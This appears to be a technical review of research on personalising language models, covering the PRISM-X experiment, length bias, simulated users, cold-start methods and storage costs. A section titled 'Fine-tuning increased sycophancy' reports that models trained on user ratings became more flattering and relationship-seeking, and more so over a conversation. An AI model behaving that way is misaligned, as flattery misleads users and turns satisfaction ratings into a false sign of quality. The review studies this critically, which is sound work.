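Pooled fine-tuning achieved three quarters of P-DPO's improvement in ratings. The individual embeddings added only about 1.5 points out of 100 to the ratings and ten cents to the weekly bids, which averaged $2.96. Kirk and colleagues estimate from the full rankings that people would rank P-DPO above the pooled model 51% of the time, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Fine-tuning's advantage over the base model was similar in all four rounds, including the one on emotional wellbeing.

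The small difference between P-DPO and the pooled model was statistically significant for ratings. It narrowly missed significance for first responses and bids after correction for multiple comparisons, and was clearly not significant for first place in the rankings.

Its size also depends on the treatment of technical failures. In 6.7% of conversations, a model returned an error message, and the pooled model did so most often. An error in the first response cost a model about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues tried several ways of dealing with this:

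| Treatment of errors | P-DPO's lead over pooled fine-tuning, in rating points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0 |
| Statistical correction for early and late errors (the main analysis) | 1.5 |
| Leave out conversations with errors | 0.9 |
| Leave out whole rounds with errors | 0.7 |
| Leave out participants who saw any error | 0.4 |

They conclude that the main findings are robust. The order of the four models is robust, but the size of P-DPO's lead is not, as it falls below one point when the affected data are left out. Its lead in first responses didn't shrink in the same way. P-DPO's odds of being picked were 11% to 13% higher than the pooled model's in the main analysis and the last two treatments, and about 24% higher when only the conversations with errors were left out.

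Even this small lead may not come entirely from personalisation, because P-DPO also uses a different loss from ordinary DPO and adds ten trained vectors to every prompt. The experiment did not test giving some participants another person's embedding or the generic one, which would have separated these effects.

The embeddings may have added so little for several reasons. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that returning participants may have raised the same topics in the same style, so the pooled model could already adapt to them through their prompts. The training data may also have revealed little about individual preferences. The responses came from 21 models from 2023, which probably varied a lot in quality, so many pairs may have had a winner that nearly everyone preferred. There were also only 46 ratings per person, compared with 8,000 comparisons per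 user in Li and colleagues' test with written preferences.

Outdated preferences are a less likely reason. When participants saw their own 2023 description of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented them, although nearly half edited it when invited to.

We also don't know how large a gain was possible. If most participants wanted roughly the same thing, 1.5 points might be a reasonable share of it. The average could also hide much larger gains for a few people with unusual tastes, like Mara in the earlier examples.

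### Prompting did worse than no personalisation

Kirk and colleagues compared each method's average rating with the number of tokens it added to the prompt. They report that P-DPO added 10 tokens and scored 65, demographic prompts added 175 and scored 52, and prompts with a profile summary added 581 and scored 59.

The last two scores don't fit the more detailed analysis in the paper's appendix. There, the type of prompt made almost no difference, while the larger model did about six points worse than the smaller one:

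| Prompting version | Estimated average rating |
|---|---|
| 8B model, profile summary | 58.4 |
| 8B model, demographics | 57.4 |
| 70B model, profile summary | 52.3 |
| 70B model, demographics | 51.4 |

The scores of 52 and 59 match the two model sizes much better than the two types of prompt, so the published figures may have the wrong labels. The appendix puts the base model at about 59. So on the 8B model, prompting was nearly as good as no personalisation, and most of the harm came from the 70B versions. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the versions minimal, but a six-point gap is slightly larger than P-DPO's whole gain over the base model.

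It's odd that a larger model did worse. The experiment had no unpersonalised 70B model, so we can't tell whether people disliked the prompts or the model. The 70B model may have done worse because it gave shorter answers, and anyone could check their length in the data that Kirk and colleagues released.

They caution that they did not optimise their prompts, and that prompting probably works better with the most capable models. The experiment is reasonable evidence that P-DPO can beat simple prompting on a small model while using far fewer tokens per request, though P-DPO needs training first. The experiment is weak evidence against the memory systems of commercial assistants, which use much stronger models and can look up individual records.

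### People picked longer answers

All four models had instructions to keep their answers to around 50 words, but their answers differed in length. First responses averaged 355 characters for the two fine-tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model.

Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant picking a response by an estimated 1.57, with several other traits held constant, such as how specific the response was. Between two otherwise equal responses, people would pick one that was 100 characters longer 61% of the time.

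We can use this figure to estimate how much of the first-response results came from length. The fine-tuned models' responses were 49 characters longer than the base model's, which alone would multiply their odds by about 1.25. The actual multipliers were 1.31 for pooled fine-tuning and 1.46 for P-DPO. Responses from the prompted model were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which predicts a multiplier of 0.82, and the actual one was 0.80. So length could explain nearly all of prompting's deficit and most of the pooled model's lead.

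Kirk and colleagues also repeated their main analyses, adjusting for length. Every figure in the next table is relative to the base model.

| Method | Odds of being the favourite first response: before, after | Odds of ranking first: before, after | Rating: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 1.46, 1.14 | 1.70, 1.19 | +5.8, +3.3 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 1.31, 1.02 | 1.60, 1.19 | +4.3, +2.5 |
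| Prompting | 0.80, 0.98 | 0.80, 1.00 | −3.6, −2.0 |

P-DPO kept some advantage over the base model on all three measures. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the individual embeddings capture preferences beyond length. But the relevant comparison is with pooled fine-tuning, since both methods learned from the same ratings. After the adjustment, the two had equal odds of ranking first, and P-DPO's lead in ratings fell from 1.5 points to 0.7, though it kept its lead in first responses.

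The adjustment may remove too much, since the extra information in a longer answer can make it better. For rankings and ratings, the adjustment also uses the length of the whole conversation, and people may talk for longer with a model they like. The first-response figures avoid this second problem.

Adding 100 characters to an answer of around 50 words makes it about a third longer, so the result doesn't imply that people want 600 words rather than 450. But it does mean that pooled fine-tuning can work against someone like Mara. It would be useful to check whether P-DPO wrote shorter answers for the participants who had asked for concise ones in 2023.

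### Fine-tuning increased sycophancy

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy covered flattery and excessive agreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The other two traits were specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content, and opinionatedness.

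| Trait | Fine-tuned models compared with the other two | Change in rating for each extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | about 0 |

The last column adjusts for length and for the other traits. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' ratings: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Specificity, the more useful trait, seems to have contributed more than the two worrying ones combined, but these are correlations and don't prove that the traits caused the higher ratings.

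The worrying traits are a problem because participants rewarded them. Training on people's choices makes a model more flattering, so people rate it higher, and developers can then use those ratings to train the next model. Kirk and colleagues cite other studies in which sycophantic AI made people behave less prosocially and relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. The average participant spent less than an hour in PRISM-X, so it couldn't measure such effects.

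In conversations with the fine-tuned models, sycophancy also built up slightly over time. When a user became more agreeable, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and this increase in sycophancy predicted a more agreeable user.

Individual embeddings didn't prevent any of this, and P-DPO had the highest average scores for both sycophancy and relationship-seeking. A developer who trains on ratings, with or without embeddings, needs to measure these traits separately, because user satisfaction will make them look like improvements.

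### Which data people are willing to share

After the conversations, participants rated six kinds of data that an AI could use to personalise its answers. They rated how useful each would be, how much control they would keep and how comfortable they would feel. The averages below combine the three ratings.

| Source of personalisation | Average acceptability out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Written instructions about how the AI should behave | 76 |
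| Ratings of the AI's answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Physical reactions recorded by a camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues class the first two methods as active, because the user supplies the information on purpose, and the other four as passive. Active methods averaged 74 and passive ones 53. Much of that difference comes from the last two methods, since the other two passive ones, chat history and demographics, average about 62.

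Full chat history scored well on usefulness (about 71) but only 58 on control. The control score matters for retrieval, which usually searches past conversations, and for routers that read past prompts. Letting users see and delete the records might raise that score, though the survey didn't test this.

Kirk and colleagues point out that P-DPO learns from ratings, one of the more acceptable sources, but their profile summaries also drew on ratings and written instructions. The survey covered where the information comes from, not whether the service stores it as a label, a vector or text, so its results don't favour embeddings over the other methods.

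### The same experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the participant's demographics, description of the AI they wanted and statement of values, but no examples of their past ratings. In one version, the simulated user read the four conversations that the real participant had held and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

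To compare a simulated ranking with the real one, they used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If the two rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in the opposite order, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. As a benchmark, Kirk and colleagues measured how closely each participant's ranking matched the order implied by that person's ratings in the same round.

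| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |
| Simulated user who read the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The benchmark is a bit high, because people gave their ratings shortly after their rankings. They would probably agree with themselves less if they repeated the whole round a week later. But the simulated users were much closer to random than to the benchmark.

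The simulated users did far better at ranking the four models overall. The model strengths estimated from their judgements correlated at 0.98 or higher with those estimated from real people's. This is a fairly easy test, because there were only four models and two were clearly better than the others. The simulated users who read the real conversations also wrongly ranked the pooled model above P-DPO, and that comparison matters most for judging individual embeddings.

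The simulated users preferred longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers to about the same degree as people did. These shared tastes are enough to identify the models with the broadest appeal without any information about a particular person, which is why the simulated users could be right overall even when they misjudged individuals' preferences.

Simulated users were also strongly biased towards the model listed first. Those who held their own conversations ranked it best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed model best 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for real people. Random ordering cancels this bias in the overall results, but not in each individual ranking.

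The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o tended to raise standard debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. It praised the models more, wrote less naturally and repeated details from its profile. The models gave GPT-4o more specific and opinionated answers than they gave real people. Starting each conversation with the participant's own opening prompt didn't make the rankings noticeably more accurate.

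### What this means for methods tested only on simulated users

Tests with simulated users can probably show that one model has broader appeal than another, but they're a poor way to check whether a model gives a particular user what that person wants. For example, when GPT-4o played PRISM users in Li and colleagues' test, it preferred P-DPO to pooled fine-tuning 62% to 66% of the time. The corresponding estimate from real people in PRISM-X was 51%. The two tests differed in other ways, including how they counted ties, so we can't attribute the whole difference to simulation.

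The problem is less direct for APM, whose simulated users don't imitate anyone. But the size of the router's gain there is weak evidence of how much real people would benefit. PRISM-X is a reason for caution, since its participants had wide-ranging tastes and still gained little from individual embeddings.

Better simulators may narrow the difference. GPT-4o was an old model by the time of the study, and Kirk and colleagues mention newer simulators trained specifically for the role. Showing the simulator a person's past judgements also helps, but only modestly so far. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, a language model without such examples correctly predicted people's judgements 45% of the time for harmlessness and 50% for helpfulness, compared with 33% for guessing. The advantage of showing it a person's own judgements rather than someone else's was largest with four to eight examples.

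Developers who use simulated users anyway should at least randomise the order of the options, as Kirk and colleagues recommend. It would also help to collect a few hundred real rankings and measure how often the simulator's answers match each person's before relying on it to compare methods.

### Where text-based personalisation fails on real conversations

PRISM-X tested prompting as a whole, so we can't tell from it which part went wrong. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divided the process into three steps and had people check each one. The language model first extracts facts and preferences from a user's conversations, then selects the ones relevant to a new prompt, and finally writes an answer that uses them.

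The first step used real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset and synthetic ones from three benchmarks. Annotators judged an additional 22% of the extracted attributes problematic when the conversations were real. GPT-5.4 then sorted the problems by cause. Over half were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user is learning French. Another 16% came from mistaking the content of a task for information about the user. For example, a request for a fictional cover letter produced a note that the user had five years of marketing experience.

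This step was fairly easy to improve. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels to flag doubtful attributes, then sent those back to the language model for revision. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

In the second step, language models selected too many attributes. Each annotator judged about 20% of the attributes to be relevant to a given prompt, while the language models selected 40% to 60%. One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about musical scales. Standard retrieval did even worse. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant attributes that a method found with the share of its selections that were relevant.

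| Method of selecting attributes | F1 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.24 |
| Similarity between text vectors | 0.38 |
| Best untrained language model | 0.52 |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements | 0.64 |

For the third step, five language models received only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. Each wrote one personalised answer and one generic answer, and the annotators compared the two. They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, where 3 means no preference, so personalisation helped very slightly overall. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just above 3, while personalisation made two smaller models' answers worse. LLM judges, which can rate answers highly for merely appearing personalised, gave higher average ratings, from 3.4 to 4.0.

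These results make it less likely that prompting failed in PRISM-X only because the models were small, since stronger models with carefully chosen attributes still gained little. However, the three annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and they agreed with each other only moderately. A user who wants bullet points may value them more than an annotator who has only read about that preference. Zhang and colleagues agree that the users themselves should ideally be the judges. A service can arrange this by sometimes showing people two answers, one written with their profile and one without, and asking which they prefer.

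## Serving new users with little data

Every participant in PRISM-X had rated dozens of answers before the test, but a service must also answer new users. At first, the service can personalise only with what a user's first prompt reveals, so a sensible default is a model tuned on everyone's preferences. The service can also ask new users what they want.

After a new user has written a few prompts, the service has some of their text but no feedback. A router can already give them a label, but P-DPO can't learn anything from prompts alone. Once the user has given feedback on a few responses, routing, user embeddings and retrieval all have data they can use.

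| Data from Tomas | Routing | User embeddings | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Default variant | Generic or average vector | No records to search |
| A few prompts | Label predicted from the prompts | Vector from an encoder that reads prompts | Preferences of users with similar prompts |
| A few labels | Variant he has scored highest | Vector fitted to the labels or borrowed from similar users | Labelled pairs, or a summary of them, in the prompt |

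Sui and colleagues tested their shared directions on sorting news articles by category, with one record from each new user. Accuracy was 80.6%, against 79.3% for a private adapter trained on the same record. Much of both scores may come from knowing how to sort news, which needs no data about the user. A new user's own texts can help with drafting. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, train a private adapter without labels by treating the user's texts as good examples and other people's as bad ones. Because other people's texts also contain things the user would like, the training loss subtracts an estimate of this overlap.

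### Three kinds of generalisation

When a paper reports that a personalisation method generalises, it can mean any of three things:

- **New prompts from known users.** Training included Mara's labels, and the method has to predict her choices on prompts it hasn't seen.
- **New users.** Training included nothing from Tomas, and the method has to serve him using the little he has supplied since.
- **New tasks or base models.** Mara's stored profile has to work for a different kind of task, or with a different language model.

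A method can do well on the first and fail on the second. Bose and colleagues measured both for LoRe, which represents each user as weights over shared rewards. PAL, in the table, represents a user as a point and scores responses by their distance from it.

| Method | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users | Simulated, known users | Simulated, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.0% | 61.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
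| Variational method | 64.6% | 58.2% | 93.9% | 84.1% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

On PRISM, PAL performed similarly to LoRe for known users but worse than the pooled model for new ones. The variational method showed the same pattern with simulated users. A developer who looked only at results for known users would have expected both methods to help a new user like Tomas.

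### How much a few labels can reveal

If a user chooses between two responses in each of *N* comparisons, there are $2^N$ possible sequences of choices. A method that uses only these choices must treat users who made the same ones identically, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2025) describes a user's choices as an *N*-bit code for this reason. Selecting each question based on earlier answers doesn't raise the limit. A service with 20 variants needs at least five choices to identify which one suits a user, because four can distinguish only 16 kinds of user.

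Real labels reveal less than this. Some questions overlap, and people contradict themselves. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability $p$, each label carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 0.53 bits at 90% consistency and 0.12 bits at 70%. Eight labels can then reliably separate about 19 kinds of user in the first case and only about two in the second.

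The limit applies only to the labels, and Tomas's prompts and stated wishes provide further information. A service can also improve the answers he gets without identifying his preferences exactly.

### Fewer labels through shared structure

Preferences are related, so Tomas doesn't have to supply labels about each one. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, give the example that people who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples. Their system, CAPE, learns such correlations from complete profiles of other users, then asks a new user a few well-chosen questions and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. Even when it modelled the correlations with linear regression, CAPE did much better than a system trained end to end with reinforcement learning.

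LoRe uses the same idea with rewards. It keeps the $B$ shared reward functions fixed and fits only the new user's weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i} -\log\sigma\big(w^\top [R(x_i,y_{w,i}) - R(x_i,y_{l,i})]\big)$$

where $R$ lists the shared rewards of a response and the sum runs over the new user's labelled pairs. A separate linear reward model for Tomas would have 4,096 numbers to fit, one for each feature in LoRe's underlying model, whereas LoRe fits at most 50. If one label shows that he values brevity, that knowledge applies to every later prompt.

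New users on PRISM had supplied about four labels each, so a ten-point lead over the pooled model is surprisingly large. One check would be to give every new user the training users' average weights. If accuracy stayed close to 71%, most of the gain would come from better shared rewards rather than from the four labels. The lead was smaller on Reddit summaries, at 66.7% against 64.3%, even though each new user supplied 50 labels.

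To choose its next question for a new user, PReF looks for the pair of responses with the largest

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1} \phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' shared rewards and $H$ measures how much the earlier answers have revealed about each combination of weights. The value is large when the plausible weights still disagree about the pair. If Tomas's answers have settled how he feels about length, the next question will be about something else. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

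They also compared methods on simulated users with two preferences each. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the unpersonalised model.

| Answers from the new user | PReF | Variational method | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

There were 84 kinds of user, so identifying one exactly takes at least seven answers. Five were still enough for most of the gain.

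In PReF's human evaluation, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF used each volunteer's first 15 choices to fit their weights on shared rewards, which it had learned entirely from simulated users. On the other 15 pairs, it beat GPT-4o 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%), so rewards learned from simulated users evidently have some value for real ones.

### Borrowing from similar users

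*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives a new user an embedding without further training. It builds a graph that links each training user to the responses they preferred or rejected. A graph neural network learns a vector for every user and response, and the product of the two vectors, $s_{u,a}$, predicts how much user $u$ likes response $a$. A reward model then learns to use the user vectors.

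When Tomas supplies some labels, CoPL finds the training users who preferred at least one of the same responses and averages their vectors:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_u w_u e_u, \qquad w_u = \frac{\exp(\gamma_u/\kappa)}{\sum_v \exp(\gamma_v/\kappa)}, \qquad \gamma_u = \sum_{(a \succ b)} \log\sigma(s_{u,a} - s_{u,b})$$

The sum in $\gamma_u$ runs over Tomas's labels, so $\gamma_u$ is the log-probability that user $u$ would have made all of his choices. The positive number $\kappa$ sets how strongly the average favours the closest matches. Suppose Tomas has made two choices, and $\kappa = 1$:

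| Training user | Chance of making Tomas's first choice | Chance of making his second | Chance of both | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 80% |
| Idris | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 7% |
| Noor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 13% |

The two chances add up to 0.90, so Mara's weight is 0.72/0.90, or 80%, and Tomas gets a vector close to hers. With $\kappa = 0.5$, her weight would be 97%.

Choi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 simulated training users of four types and 100 new ones, all with 16 labels each. The smaller of their two language models gave these results:

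| Method | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 55.7% |
| Embedding fitted to the new user's labels | 59.2% |
| Plain average of the neighbours' embeddings | 59.9% |
| CoPL's weighted average | 61.6% |
| Separate model for each type, with the type known | 61.3% |

CoPL did as well as a model that knew each user's type. Fitting an embedding directly to the labels did worse than even a plain average, probably because 16 labels are too few to fit a whole vector. CoPL's lead over the pooled model depended on how much users disagreed, and was 1.1 points with only two types of user.

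This was an easy version of the new-user problem, because two consistent, well-chosen labels can separate four types, and about 2,500 training users shared each new user's type. Real users are more varied, and an average of training users can't represent someone whose tastes lie outside their range. LoRe has a similar limit because its weights are non-negative.

CoPL had more trouble with new responses than with new users. Its graph predicted known users' choices with 90.0% accuracy when the responses were already in the graph. Its reward model, which had to score new responses, was 62.6% accurate for known users and only one percentage point less accurate for new users. With data like these, a better reward model would help Tomas more than a better way of matching him to other people.

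### Training a model to read a few labels

FSPO puts the new user's labelled pairs into the prompt, as retrieval does, but trains the language model to use them. The training resembles GPO's. Each step puts some of one user's pairs in the prompt and applies a loss similar to DPO's to another of that user's pairs. The model can then adapt to Tomas without changes to its weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies a related idea to reward models, learning a starting point that a few labels can adjust.

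Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated users with detailed written personas. If a persona didn't settle a choice, a language model picked an answer and added the reason to the persona, so that later labels would agree with it. This made the labels much more consistent than a real person's would be. On new simulated users, FSPO's win rate against the original model depended heavily on the number of labels:

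| Labelled pairs in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 82.6% |

A model listed only as "IPO", the name of the loss function, had a win rate of 72.4%. It was probably trained on pooled data, with no access to the user's pairs. If so, FSPO needed more than four labels to beat pooled training. A second version of FSPO writes a description of the user before answering. With eight labels, its win rate was 90.3%, about the same as that of a model with the true persona in its prompt (90.9%).

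In a test with 50 people, participants labelled some pairs before comparing FSPO's answers with a baseline's. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons against the original model and 72.3% against a model fine-tuned on varied answers without preference training. Neither baseline had learned from pooled preferences. In the simulated test, the IPO model beat the original by a similar margin, so general improvement, rather than personalisation, could explain all of FSPO's advantage in the human test.

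### When the training users are diverse enough

All of these methods rely on other users' choices to reveal the shared structure. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when those choices are sufficient, using the same model as LoRe and PReF. User $i$'s reward is $\lambda_i^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\lambda_i$ holds the user's weights and $\phi$ the shared features. The theorem makes several assumptions:

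- The set of users is finite and fixed, and users and prompts arrive at random.
- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to more than two options.
- The true features and weights are among those the learner considers. That set is closed and bounded, and rewards vary continuously.
- For every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin.

The learner refits the features and weights after every choice and favours the responses it currently rates highest. Its regret is the total difference in reward over time between each user's best response and the one it ranks first.

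The diversity condition concerns rival features $\phi'$ that, with almost the same user weights, would lead to worse recommendations. For all such rivals, the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\, g\big], \qquad g = \phi' - \phi, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top\big]$$

must stay above some positive constant. (Both sets of features are first shifted to average zero for each prompt.) In other words, any mistake in the features that would change a recommendation must show up in somebody's choices. It is enough for $G$ to be invertible, which means that the users' weights between them cover every direction in the feature space.

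If the condition holds, Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed bound however long the service runs. If it fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For learning from a fixed dataset, the number of choices needed to reduce expected regret to $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Kang describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but the necessity result may be trivially true as stated. The quantity above is the average squared difference between the rewards under the two sets of features, with the same weights. If it shrinks to zero as the weights converge, the rival's rewards approach the true ones, so its recommendations can't remain clearly worse. The third assumption therefore seems to guarantee the condition. The paper's theorem for fixed datasets doesn't include a diversity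 condition.

The theorem also doesn't cover users who join later, though diversity among the training users matters more for them. Suppose there are two shared features, brevity and humour, and every training user weights them equally. The service can learn only the sum of the two from their choices, which is enough to serve those users. But if a new user, Tomas, wants short answers without jokes, the service can't tell from the training data which part of the sum is brevity.

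A service should collect labels from many people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features (2025)* derives an error bound, part of which shrinks only with more raters, however many labels each one gives. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest when each rater gives one, but in practice the service needs at least two labels from the same person to see which preferences go together.

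### Moving a profile to another model

A user embedding works only with the model that learned to use it. Even two training runs of PReF on the same data can give the same user different weights, because a change in the weights can be offset by a change in the shared reward functions. A service that replaces its base model has to fit each user's embedding again, so it should keep the original preference labels.

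A text profile doesn't have this problem, since any language model can read it. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, AlignXplore+, to write summaries that help another model predict the user's later choices. They then gave the same summaries to different models:

| Model reading the summary | Recommendation, training datasets | Choosing responses, training dataset | Recommendation, new dataset | Choosing responses, new datasets |
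|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (default) | 78.9% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.4% | 69.9% | 77.8% | 75.7% |

The largest drop from the default model was seven points. The trained summaries also beat those from an untrained Qwen3-8B on all four measures with both of the other readers.

A readable profile can still be useless for a new task, and profiles transferred between tasks in only one direction. Summaries of people's choices between chatbot responses predicted which news articles they would prefer 74.9% of the time. Summaries of their news clicks predicted their choices between responses 51.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

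Summaries can also lose information that a new model could have used. On film recommendations, Qwen3-8B was right 88.6% of the time with the raw history and 75.8% with the summary. A service that expects to change models should keep each user's raw history as well as the summary.

### When preferences change

*CAPTURE (2026)* distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring changes in a user's preferences from context switches, where the user has different preferences in different domains at the same time, as Mara does for spreadsheets and contracts. A service that treats a context switch as a change would overwrite a preference that is still correct.

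Many interests seem to be fairly stable. *PersonaMem-v3 (2026)* analysed 1,554 sustained patterns in real users' engagement with categories of content. Users kept returning to the category in 77% of these patterns, and their interest faded in 13%. These figures describe topics, so preferences about style may change more or less often.

How quickly a service can respond depends on what it stores:

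- **Routing.** The service reruns the router on recent prompts, which is quick, but the label may not change until new prompts outweigh old ones.
- **Looked-up embeddings.** P-DPO needs another training run.
- **Embeddings from recent data.** CoPL can recompute its average, and LoRe and PReF can refit the user's weights while giving old labels less influence.
- **Retrieval and FSPO.** A new record or label is available immediately, but older ones that contradict it remain until the service removes them or ranks them lower.
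- **Profile summaries.** A language model can rewrite the old summary using the new records. AlignXplore+ averaged 73.2% across nine benchmarks when it worked this way and 75.1% when it read the full history at once.

If the service keeps only Mara's last eight labels, it can again distinguish at most 256 kinds of user.

Models can also be slow to accept new evidence. *HorizonBench (2026)* tests conversations in which an event implies a new preference before the user states it. It links models' errors to earlier evidence that they favour old information over new. Dating the records and telling the model to prefer recent ones may help.

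Personalisation can even hide a change in what a user wants. If the service always gives Mara short answers, she never gets to choose a long one. *PREFER (2026)* found a similar problem in a system that summarises product reviews and updates its estimate of the user's interests after each piece of feedback. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect of the products to another, the estimates lagged behind. A version that chose its evidence with some randomness recovered better than one that didn't. Occasionally offering Mara a different kind of answer would serve the same purpose.

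### Holding out users for a test

The way a developer divides the data determines which kind of generalisation a test measures. Shenfeld and colleagues divide both users and prompts, which gives four groups of labels:

| | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Training users** | Train the shared model | Test new prompts from known users |
| **Held-out users** | Fit each new user's vector or profile | Test new users |

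The developer should choose the held-out users first and keep all their data out of training, including the training of any router, retriever or summariser. The developer also needs a separate group of users for tuning settings. *CAPTURE*, for example, uses 288 users for training, 96 for development and 96 for testing. If preferences may change, the labels used to fit a profile should be older than those used to test it.

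When testing on simulated users, it is worth holding out whole types of user from training, as well as individuals. The new users in CoPL's tests all belonged to types it had trained on. In one of FSPO's tests, with eight labels, the win rate was 80.4% for types of user in the training data and 73.6% for new combinations of the same traits.

The developer can then measure accuracy with zero, one, two, four and eight labels from each new user, using the same test prompts each time. The pooled model is the baseline. Repeating the test with another new user's labels shows whether any gain depends on having the right person's data.

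To test a new base model, the developer also runs it with each user's existing profile and compares the results with those from a profile rebuilt for the new model from the same records. Embeddings have to be rebuilt, so the useful measurement for them is how many stored labels the new model needs to match the old one's accuracy.

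## Estimating training, storage and serving costs

Accuracy tests leave out several costs, including that of rebuilding embeddings for a new base model. The illustrative totals in this section are for a hypothetical service with a million users that runs Llama-3.1-8B, whose token vectors contain 4,096 numbers each. They depend on the assumptions stated with them, so a developer would need to substitute figures from the real service.

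### Storage

Suppose every stored number takes two bytes, there are 20 variants, and each user embedding is ten soft tokens long. Each user has 500 records of 200 tokens, with four bytes of text per token. Each record also has a vector of 1,024 numbers for similarity search.

| What the service stores | Per user | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Router label | 5 bits, or 1 byte in practice | 1 MB |
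| Weights on ten shared embedding components | 20 bytes | 20 MB |
| Profile summary of 581 tokens | 2.3 KB | 2.3 GB |
| Separate ten-token embedding | 82 KB | 82 GB |
| Raw history with search vectors | 1.4 MB | 1.4 TB |
| Private LoRA adapter | 27 MB | 27 TB |

The weights in the second row also need one 0.8 MB copy of the shared components. The adapter has rank 16 and changes the four attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. Two of these matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and two are 4,096 by 1,024, so the adapter needs 16 × 26,624 numbers per layer, or 13.6 million in total.

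Disk space probably doesn't limit any of these methods, since a few large server drives can hold 27 TB. The differences in storage are also smaller in practice, because a service has to keep the histories too if it is going to rerun its router or refit its embeddings.

### Training and the work before it

Spohn and colleagues trained their router in about an hour on one H100 GPU, and their soft prompt with its LoRA adapter in about two GPU-hours. Neither figure includes generating and scoring the training responses. The router needs 80,000 of these, or 20 per user. The embedding method may need twice as many, because the paper describes generating 20 responses for each of the two prompts in a user's history.

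We can estimate the missing hours from timings in *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where Llama-3.1-8B took 28.9 milliseconds to write each token on one A800 GPU. If responses average 300 tokens, writing 80,000 of them one at a time would take 193 hours. If writing 64 at once didn't slow the GPU down, it would take about three hours, still three times as long as training the router. Spohn and colleagues used a much larger model to write the responses and another large model to judge them, so they probably needed much more GPU time than this.

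Human ratings would cost far more. If people spent 30 seconds on each response and earned the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, 80,000 ratings would cost £8,000.

Profile summaries need no training, but a language model has to process every user's history. In this example, each history is 100,000 tokens, for a total of 100 billion. Cao and colleagues' model took 108 milliseconds to process a 1,024-token prompt. At that rate, processing all the histories would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, though very long prompts would take longer per token.

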